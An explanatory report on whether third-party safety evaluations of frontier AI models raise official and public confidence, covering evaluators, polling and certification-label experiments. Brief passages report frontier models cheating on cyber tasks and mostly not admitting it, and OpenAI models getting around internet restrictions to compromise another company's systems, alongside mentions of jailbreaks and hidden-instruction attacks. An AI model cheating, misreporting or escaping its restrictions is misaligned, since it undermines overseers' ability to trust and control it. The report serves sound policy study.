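# Do published third-party evaluations raise government and public confidence in the safety of frontier AI models?

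## What is a third-party evaluation, and what would it mean for one to raise confidence?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models test them for safety before release. A third-party evaluation is a test of a model or its safeguards by a body other than the developer, such as a government institute or a private organisation.

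Supporters of third-party evaluations expect them to build trust as well as find faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that more transparency can advance public trust, and names third-party evaluation as one of the main ways to increase transparency. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* argues that adoption of AI is outrunning trust in it, and that "assurance", the work of measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, can help close the gap. These are predictions about how people react to information. Whether they come true depends on what the evaluator tested, who hears of the result, and what the result gives them reason to think.

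### What evaluators test

Many third-party evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the British and American government evaluators released a joint study of Kimi K3, a model whose files anyone can download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a test that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. A high score means the model could be more useful to attackers.

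Other tests examine the safeguards meant to prevent people from misusing such abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes how testers look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), try to weaken the model's limits over a long conversation, or look for cases where two safety policies conflict. The Forum concedes that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. The chemistry test DualChem also found weaknesses. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially harmful.

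Evaluators also study how a model tends to behave when it is left to work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a British government test in which all five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Differences between models can be very large. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker, run by the start-up Gray Swan, that includes attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model processes. Those attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time.

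Finally, outsiders assess the companies. Some of these assessments need only public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. One policy received 50% on third-party replication because the company promised to release its evaluation materials but did not require anybody to repeat the tests. In more intrusive assessments, evaluators work inside the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first of these to March 2026, and argues that testing a model from outside, before release, gives little insight into risks that arise within the company. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI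 company.

A good result in one of these areas does not imply a good result in the others. For example, knowing that a model resists jailbreaks provides almost no information about what its developer lets it do inside the company.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use the terms "evaluation" and "verification" loosely, but the difference affects how much a reader can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training.

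In an audit, an auditor with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues said that frontier AI auditing, by their full definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted an outside review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples at their lowest level of assurance.

In certification, the issuer sets criteria, decides whether a product meets them and, if it does, lets the maker display a label, usually without the detailed results. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will pay for such labels if buyers avoid products without them. Because buyers usually see only the label, an experiment with labels measures something rather different from how people react to a forty-page report with mixed findings.

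Evaluations can be more or less independent. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who check a developer's own tests, assessors who bring their own methods, and specialists who extend the developer's in-house testing. The specialists may be very useful to the company, but a member of the public who reads that "external experts" took part may think they independently checked the developer's work, when they actually helped produce it.

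### Who evaluates, and what readers get to see

The best-known government evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are, so its first audience is officials. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* calls it the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. CAISI was also called a safety institute until 2025, and according to FedScoop it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

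Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do autonomously, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from the people overseeing it. Universities also publish evaluations, and so do commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Scale AI, the company behind DualChem. Many of these evaluators depend on the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

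Third-party evaluation results are disclosed in different ways, and sometimes not at all. The Kimi K3 assessment has its own public page, with charts and confidence intervals. More often, the evaluator's work is reduced to a paragraph in a system card, the developer's own report on a model. Brundage and colleagues found that these paragraphs frequently leave out the methods. Other results are shared only in confidential briefings to the developer or to officials. These can be useful even without publicity, since AISI and CAISI have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Some results are never disclosed. Evaluators with privileged access usually work under private contracts, and developers can substantially influence what they test, when they test it, and whether anyone else learns the results. Because outsiders can't count the undisclosed results, a public record that shows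 no problems is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Confidence, trustworthiness and warranted confidence

Confidence is how likely a person or institution thinks it is that a model is acceptably safe. Trustworthiness is whether the model, or the company behind it, deserves that confidence. People can have confidence in a model or company that doesn't deserve it, or lack confidence in one that does.

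The philosopher Onora O'Neill has built her work on trust around this gap. She writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Her usual example is Bernard Madoff, whose clients lost their savings because they trusted him. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies the point to audits. She argues that an audit is valuable because, when done well, it shows who is trustworthy and who is not, which gives people reasons to trust or to refuse trust. An audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is useful only to swindlers.

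Publication alone does not meet O'Neill's standard. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, follow or assess it.

Warranted confidence, then, is confidence that matches the strength of the evidence. Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a minister thinks it 70% likely that a model is acceptably safe, and an evaluator's tests give a clean result for 90% of safe models but also for 60% of unsafe ones. A clean report should raise her confidence to

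0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%.

That is a modest gain. If only 10% of unsafe models could pass, the same clean report would justify about 95% confidence. An adverse report, one that finds a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard or unsafe behaviour, should lower her confidence to about 37% with the weak test and 21% with the strong one.

This is a problem for anyone who promises that publishing evaluations will raise confidence, because a well-calibrated reader cannot expect, on average, to be reassured by a report she has not yet read. Before the minister opens the report from the weak test, she should expect a clean result with probability 81% and an adverse one with probability 19%. The average of her two possible levels of confidence, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly the 70% she started with.

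Confidence can rise across a whole population for good reasons. People may start out more suspicious than the evidence justifies, or the prospect of outside testing may make the models safer. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who anticipate independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. But if confidence rose no matter what the reports contained, that would suggest readers were responding to the fact of testing and ignoring the findings.

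Stated support for testing is different from confidence in a model's safety. A voter may want independent tests because she distrusts the developers, and her answer to a pollster is weak evidence of what she will think once the results are published.

### From a test to a decision

For a published evaluation to improve a decision by way of its readers, six things have to happen. Each can fail.

1. Somebody publishes the result. Brundage and colleagues found system cards that mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, and cases in which developers used evaluators without naming them.
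2. The intended readers notice it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, counted 449 evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2026. That is nearly eleven a month, and a legislator with other duties will miss most of them.
3. They understand it. A reader used to school marks could easily take a high score on ExploitBench as praise for the model.
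4. They believe it. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that funding links and personal ties between evaluators and policy advocates give sceptics a ready excuse to dismiss the findings.
5. They change their minds about the safety of frontier models. O'Neill remarks that one can trust a particular bank manager and still have little trust in bank managers. In the same way, a reader may accept a reassuring report on one model and think no better of frontier AI in general.
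6. They act differently. Casper and his co-authors traced 211 adverse findings and could document some uptake in policy for 40 of them. Only one case involved binding action.

Losses compound across the six steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the step before, only about 26% of results would get through all six (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80% is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real rates, but the example shows that most results can be lost even when no single step is especially weak.

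An evaluation can also change decisions without changing confidence. A confidential briefing can change a developer's decision without the public knowing, and a purchasing rule can require an agency to act on a report that its staff do not believe. Neither better decisions nor a change in confidence proves that the other occurred.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The best evidence that reports change confidence would come from an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to see an evaluation or not, then compare the two groups' views. Random assignment would rule out most other explanations for a difference between them.

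A comparison of attitudes before and after publication is weaker evidence, because other events in the same period can also change attitudes. For example, O'Neill observed in 2009 that decades of ever stricter accountability had coincided with polls showing declining trust, and she suspected that accountability of this kind was the wrong remedy. But scandals or a change in the press could have produced the same trend. By 2017, she described the polls as showing little change in recent years.

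Another method is to reconstruct a decision from documents and testimony. This can show that officials had a report and cited it, but it seldom shows what they would have done without it. It also misses whatever nobody wrote down, so the Belfer Center's count of 40 covers only documented uptake and may understate the true figure. We may still learn more about what governments do from a careful reconstruction than from an experiment on members of the public.

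Polls rank lower for this purpose. They measure attitudes well, but O'Neill's complaint is that attitudes can be unrelated to the evidence. Partnership on AI cites a survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over twenty years, but that result doesn't show whether an evaluation report would change their view. Argument without data ranks last. It can identify a mechanism worth testing, and most claims that evaluations build trust are still of this kind.

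Bommasani and colleagues would object to ranking types of evidence too strictly. They argue that medicine can insist on randomised trials, but the science of AI is too immature for that, so policymakers should also draw on history, simulation and reasoned analysis. That seems right for risks that have not yet materialised. It does not justify accepting weaker evidence on whether evaluations raise confidence, because how readers react to a document is about as easy to test as anything in social science.

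But a narrow search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that randomly assigned people to read a real evaluation report on a frontier model and then measured their confidence in the model's safety. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

Two studies of related questions used methods that could be adapted to test whether a third-party evaluation raises confidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomised participants to see a general warning about AI or no warning, had them talk with a model that tried to change their minds, and recorded their trust in AI before and after. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) recruited people online, showed them messages about the risks of AI health information, took them through scripted chatbot conversations, and then asked how much they trusted the technology and how confident they felt about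 relying on it. Replacing the warning with an evaluator's report would be a small change to either design. Both studies tested general cautions about AI, not an outside body's findings about a particular frontier model.

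## What do polls show about public support for independent testing?

Large majorities in the United States and Britain say in polls that they want someone to test powerful AI systems. The size of the majority depends a lot on the question, and few of the questions cover how people would react to the results.

### The 89% figure

The highest American figures come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which the polling company sponsored itself. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Two of the regulations it asked about each had 89% support, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. One would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems, and the other would have those systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports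 that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review.

The question format helped produce numbers this high. The published results show four possible answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no "not sure", and the questions mentioned no costs. In the same survey, 69% supported the much more drastic idea of making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Americans may really want that, but when Verasight told a random half of the sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, support fell to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. A campaign against mandatory testing could presumably change the minds of some of the 89%.

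Another question, from Verasight, did let people say they had no opinion. It asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a particular model was safe. The two were in a dispute over a model at the time, probably the dispute described in Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, in which a government directive of 12 June effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. In response, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

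The possible answers did not include an independent evaluator. Verasight found that nearly nine in ten people want outside evaluators to review models, but it did not ask whether they would believe those evaluators' reports.

### Adding the case against

A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute had polled 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), presents the results as evidence that most voters want binding oversight. The institute also wrote the questions, which is a reason for caution, but many of the questions included an argument on each side, so they test support harder than Verasight's do.

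AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents supported government testing of advanced AI models, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure. The question described experts checking the models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. It then gave the supporters' argument that the government could catch serious risks early, and the critics' argument that the government could gain too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development.

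The institute asked about oversight in several other ways. The last column below leaves out unsure respondents for a fairer comparison with a poll that didn't offer that answer.

| What voters considered | In favour | Against | In favour, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 77% |
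| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 85% |

Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap with Verasight's 89%, but support for government testing is still 17 points lower. The critics' argument may have reduced support. Voters may also prefer independent evaluators to government ones, or the two samples may differ. The two polls aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

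The polls agree that the public favors oversight. The institute found majority support in every version of the question, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing. Support was weaker among younger voters, and only half of those aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review.

### Britain

The main British figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for binding regulation of AI. In November 2024, it and the Alan Turing Institute had NatCen survey 3,513 UK residents. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the sample came from a probability-based panel, meaning the pollster selects members at random instead of letting people sign up. This sample is therefore stronger than the AI Policy Institute's. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports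 that over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

The institute asked directly about testing in a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% thought it important that somebody independent regulates AI. Also, 89% agreed that companies should hold AI products back "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

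Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, uses these results to argue that requiring AI to be "safe before sale" would build public confidence faster than light regulation. The poll supports the claim that Britons want such a rule, but her claim that it would make them more confident is a prediction about its effects.

### Whom would people trust with the job?

Americans agree much more about the need for oversight of AI than about who should be in charge of it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the top score and 78% gave six or more. Six is a low threshold for calling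 something important, so the 48% figure is perhaps more informative.

Respondents then chose who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose a public-private or multinational partnership.

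The survey asked who should run advanced AI systems, not who should evaluate them, although the paper's chart is titled "Who should oversee advanced AI?" Someone could want a private company to operate a model and a government laboratory to test it, and the survey would record only the first preference. Sargent and colleagues worded the question this way because they thought the public would find it easier to answer than one about the structure of governance.

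Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as declining to answer. That may be right for many respondents, but others may have considered every institution on the list and trusted none of them. Appointing an overseer would probably do little to reassure those people. The survey cannot show how many respondents were of each kind.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of polling, found that people in North America and Europe generally support careful management and regulation of AI. But they often have only low to moderate trust in technology companies or governments to do it well.

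### Making people choose

Respondents can support a regulation in a poll without giving anything up. A conjoint experiment introduces a small trade-off by asking them to choose between two policies, each described as a bundle of features that researchers vary at random. Because the features are randomized, researchers can compare how often people choose bundles with and without a feature, and attribute the difference to that feature.

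*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on its use in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

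The purpose of the rule affected people's choices most. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

These figures understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and so it could not affect the choice. If the split in those pairs was even, safety must have won about 60% of the pairs in which the purposes differed:

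0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%.

That is a clear preference, but much less one-sided than 89%. Some of the difference may be due to careless answers. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, and 39% failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one. Each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so the order did not bias the comparison, but people who choose without reading pull every result towards 50%. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among respondents who passed the check.

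The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from zero. The preference was also about 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Ministers and senior officials tend to resemble the first group, so polls of the general public may overstate the preference for safety among people in government.

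Independent testing was not one of the features. The feature comparing governments with firms was about who would write the rules, so its small effect does not mean that people are indifferent to who tests the models. Adding one feature for who does the testing, and another for whether the results are public, would show how much people value independent testing when they have to give up something else for it.

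### Predicting one's own trust

Some polls address confidence more directly by asking people how they would feel if a policy changed. Just Capital, which studies how companies can earn public trust and wants them to disclose more about AI, surveyed 1,000 US adults online on 18 August 2026. Its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and that 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models.

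Even in this poll, at least 17% of the sample wanted the slowdown without expecting to trust models more, since 72% wanted it and only 55% expected their trust to rise.

The British survey of November 2024 had a similar result. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said that laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. This means more people expected that regulation would make them more comfortable, but it does not show that anyone had become more comfortable.

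Such predictions may not show how people would react to actual evaluation reports, because respondents have to imagine the evaluation and the question does not say how it turned out. Someone who imagines a careful test will probably assume that the model passes or that the developer fixes it before release. That person may feel differently after reading that the model helped an attacker break into a bank.

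The question also combines the slowdown with the evaluation. People might trust models more because developers had extra time to fix faults, even without any published evaluations. Saying that a policy would increase your trust is also a natural way to express approval of it, so the answer may do little more than repeat respondents' support for the slowdown.

Polls could mislead even if respondents accurately predict their own reactions. The minister waiting for the result of the weak test had an 81% chance of seeing a clean report. If a pollster had asked whether the report would increase her confidence, she could truthfully have answered "probably", even though her expected change in confidence was zero. A public made up of people like her could tell pollsters that evaluations would increase their trust, but be no more trusting on average after reading them.

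The 55% may still be right, since slower releases might well produce safer models and people might notice. A pollster could test this by recording people's predictions, showing them real reports with good and bad results, and then asking them again.

### Has the public heard of the evaluators?

METR's name on a report can reassure people only if they know something about METR. Verasight's questionnaire has no question about METR, AISI or CAISI, so we can only estimate indirectly how many Americans have heard of them. When Verasight showed people a list of AI tools, 90% said they had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. A testing body that sells nothing to the public is unlikely to be better known than Claude, which companies advertise and journalists often write about.

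Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. Only about 23% got all three right, and these questions are easier than explaining how METR differs from an AI company's own testers.

People can support an evaluator without knowing much about it. The AI Policy Institute reports that about two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office, but a respondent could easily agree to that without having known the office existed. A poll could measure awareness directly by asking which evaluators people recognise and including one or two invented names, since some people claim to recognise anything on a list.

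### What stated support can show

The polls are good evidence that laws requiring tests would be popular, at least at first. Majorities back testing in both countries and in both American parties, even when the question includes objections. This is useful to legislators who wonder whether voters will punish them for supporting such a law.

The exact percentages deserve less weight, partly because of agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements all favored caution, such as requiring a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with them, more than supported oversight in any of the institute's other question formats. The statements also differed in content, so bias may explain only part of the gap. Agreement bias clearly did not determine every answer in the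 British poll, where only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules, although the same people had heavily backed caution.

The 56% who could not judge the dispute over Anthropic's model could still reasonably support independent review, just as people can want restaurant inspections without knowing how an inspector works. But support for the general idea is weak evidence of how they would respond to a particular evaluator's findings, which may be technical, mixed or in conflict with the developer's account.

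Support for testing can also come from a lack of confidence in AI. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves. Older people were more worried and more supportive of disclosure. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control and 63% strongly supported publishing test results, compared with 34% and 47% of adults under 30. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people who saw AI as risky had the strongest preference for safety rules.

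Just Capital's results complicate this pattern. People who used AI every day, and so presumably trust it enough to rely on it, were more likely than others to want a slowdown and to say that it would increase their trust (72%, against 55% of all adults). The people who most want the tests may be the hardest to reassure, and if published evaluations reassure anyone, it may be daily users first, because they have a practical reason to care about the results.

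## Do certification and audit labels raise trust in AI systems?

Experiments on certification labels typically compare people's trust ratings of the same AI system with and without a label, whereas polls ask people to predict their own trust. A label raised trust by about a point on a seven-point scale in some experiments but made no clear difference in others. Most of the experiments used invented tools and favourable labels, so they provide limited evidence about frontier models.

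### A label on a hiring tool

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, reports the largest gains, in three experiments. Participants imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a certification label for "trustworthy AI", with a text explaining what it meant. All participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. Some statements measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system can do its job ("MyJob is competent"). Others measured affective trust, the feeling that it means well ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). A third set measured whether participants intended to use such systems.

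The researchers recruited participants for the first two experiments through social media and direct messages. Most lived in Germany, and the average age was about 28. The second experiment added a longer label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. For the third, the researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas to match the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave half of these participants low-stakes tools, such as a music recommender, instead of the hiring system.

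Because every answer lies on a scale from 1 to 7, the results translate directly into points on that scale.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 people) | Simple label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second (232 people) | Simple label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second (232 people) | Longer label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
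| Third (846 people) | Longer label | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The third experiment deserves the most weight because its sample was the largest and the closest to the general public. The label was only a logo and a paragraph of text, but it raised average cognitive trust from 4.27 to 5.06, about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary).

The second experiment's result is harder to believe. It used the same simple label, invented tool and kind of recruitment as the first, yet the gain in cognitive trust was more than twice as large. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.52 to 1.38 points and 1.75 to 2.36 points, do not overlap. Judging by the standard errors, the second gain was more than two standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Something besides the label probably differed between the two experiments.

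The experiments measured only what people said they intended to do, and nobody could adopt MyJob, so they do not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that labels "increase adoption". The paper also argues that labels raise people's intention to use a system by raising their trust in it. The statistics fit that account, but participants answered the questions on trust and intention in the same sitting, so a general good impression could have raised both.

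In the third experiment, participants understood that a hiring system mattered more to them than a music recommender, but the label raised trust by about the same amount for both. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may use the label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already dealt with whatever could go wrong. If so, participants were responding to the fact of certification and gave little thought to what the certifier would have needed to check in each case.

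### Smaller gains, and no gain

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used an existing label, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, which covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults, each of whom picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label.

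With a label, trust rose by 9.1 points in the high-stakes cases, from 49.4 to 58.5, and by 6.6 points in the low-stakes cases, from 66.7 to 73.3. On a seven-point scale those gains would be about 0.55 and 0.39 points, clearly smaller than the gains for MyJob. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes AI less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

These gains may also be overestimates, because the survey had no control group. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71% said it would. Participants who had just said yes probably felt some pressure to give a higher rating the second time. A group that rated the AI twice without hearing about the label would have shown how much ratings change without it.

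*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in AI systems. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan before they collected data, which makes it harder to go looking for a positive result afterwards.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a stronger form of assurance. Its 520 participants, recruited on Prolific, imagined investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser and no further information. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. A third learned that the adviser had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser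 for comparison.

The type of assurance made almost no difference to trust, although participants' sense of how well they understood the adviser did vary. This is discouraging because the assurances differed greatly in strength. Testing can only show that a system behaves well in the cases tested, whereas a proof covers every possible input for the property it concerns. If trust tracked the strength of the evidence, the proof should have raised it most. Wischnewski and colleagues found that their participants wanted verification more than any other kind of assurance but understood it least, which may partly explain the result.

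The median investment was 30% higher for the verified adviser, so verification could have changed people's behaviour even though it did not change their stated trust. But it would be unwise to rely on this result. The paper reports the difference only descriptively, and at least one figure in its abstract must be wrong, because it lists €10,000 as the amount participants had to invest and €50,000 and €65,000 as the median investments. The two null findings also share an author, Magdalena Wischnewski, so they are not entirely independent.

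### Why the experiments disagree

Wischnewski and colleagues explain their result with the idea of a trust tipping point. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label helps when trust in a system is low but adds nothing once trust passes a certain level. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, give a different version, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme.

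The Swiss survey fits the first version, since trust rose most where it started lowest. This pattern could also be a ceiling effect, because people who already rate an AI at 80 out of 100 can't go much higher. The third MyJob experiment fits less well. Without a label, participants had about a third of a point less cognitive trust in the high-stakes tools than in the low-stakes ones, but the label raised trust in both equally.

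The text beside the label may also explain the increase in trust. In the third MyJob experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from the European Commission's expert group. Any of these statements might raise trust without a logo, so people who see only the logo could react less strongly. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check whether participants noticed or understood the label. Explanatory text cannot fully explain the results, though, because Tausch and colleagues also told participants that the certifying agency was reliable, and it barely helped.

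The control groups differed too. In the third MyJob experiment, all participants read that some AI systems have a label showing that they meet the criteria for trustworthiness. The control group then read that the system in front of them "has not received a certification label". This design sensibly made both groups equally aware that labels exist, but a participant could easily take the sentence to mean that the system had failed an inspection. The 0.79-point gap may therefore combine a gain from having a label with a loss from lacking one. Most real products carry no statement about certification, and neither did the basic adviser in the investment study.

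A third group that heard nothing about certification would show how much of the effect is a reward for certification and how much is a penalty for lacking it. Until that is tested, the first MyJob experiment offers a partial check. Its description includes no such sentence, and it found a similar gain of 0.95 points, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Sampling probably matters less than one might expect. The participants in the first two MyJob experiments may have been unusually receptive to a label, because they were young and well educated and rated their own understanding of AI as fairly good. But the label also worked on the broader British sample in the third experiment, and Tausch and colleagues found almost no effect among people from the same platform, Prolific.

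### Trust in the issuer

Wischnewski and colleagues did find that trust increased in one group, people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Scharowski and colleagues' description of a certifier as a "trust surrogate", because a consumer who cannot judge the AI can rely on the certifier's judgement instead. On this account, a label can raise trust only among people who already trust the issuer.

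This finding is limited because people already had opinions of the issuer before the study. Those who trust the issuer may be more trusting in general, and so more likely to accept a seal from anyone. A better test would show everyone the same seal and randomly vary the institution named on it.

Interviews support the idea that a label's issuer matters, though they cannot measure how much. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 members of the public, who stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess. One suggested that an NGO should run the scheme. Another said the label's four categories were "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Only two of the 12 thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected.

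Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work, and showed them labels modelled on the European Union's energy ratings. The labels reported properties such as a model's accuracy and energy use, so they concerned efficiency more than safety. The interviewees' trust depended most on how usable the labels were and how credible the issuer was. One called a label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They disagreed about whether a third party should do the certifying or companies could do it themselves.

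A label from an issuer with a poor reputation could lower trust. *Why So Skeptical?*, a study of the seals that online businesses display on their websites, found that consumers become sceptical when a seal is unreliable or its issuer lacks credibility. This scepticism makes them more likely to suspect manipulation and less likely to feel protected. People could react the same way to an AI evaluator that approved a model shortly before a public failure, though this evidence comes from websites rather than AI models.

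This is a serious limitation for frontier models. Private evaluators such as METR are probably too little known for their approval to raise public trust much, and they depend on developers, which is the kind of tie the Swiss interviewees objected to. A government evaluator avoids some of these problems, but its approval would presumably mean less to people who distrust the government.

### What happens to systems without a label?

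A label on one system can also lower trust in an unlabelled system seen after it. In the third MyJob experiment, participants rated two tools. Half saw a labelled tool and then an unlabelled one, and the other half saw two unlabelled tools. People who had seen a label gave the second tool an average cognitive trust rating of 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had not. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32. Their affective trust was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

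So the label moved some trust from one system to another as well as creating some. Whether overall trust would rise depends on how many systems carry labels. Suppose a share *p* of systems have one, each labelled system gains 0.79 points of cognitive trust, and each unlabelled system loses 0.30. The gains and losses cancel out when

0.79*p* = 0.30(1 − *p*), or *p* ≈ 0.28.

Average trust across all systems would fall if fewer than about 28% of them had labels, according to a rough calculation that assumes the effects stay the same whatever the share of labelled systems. The calculation also relies on an experiment in which the researchers told people outright that the second tool had no label. With real products, many people would not notice that a label was missing.

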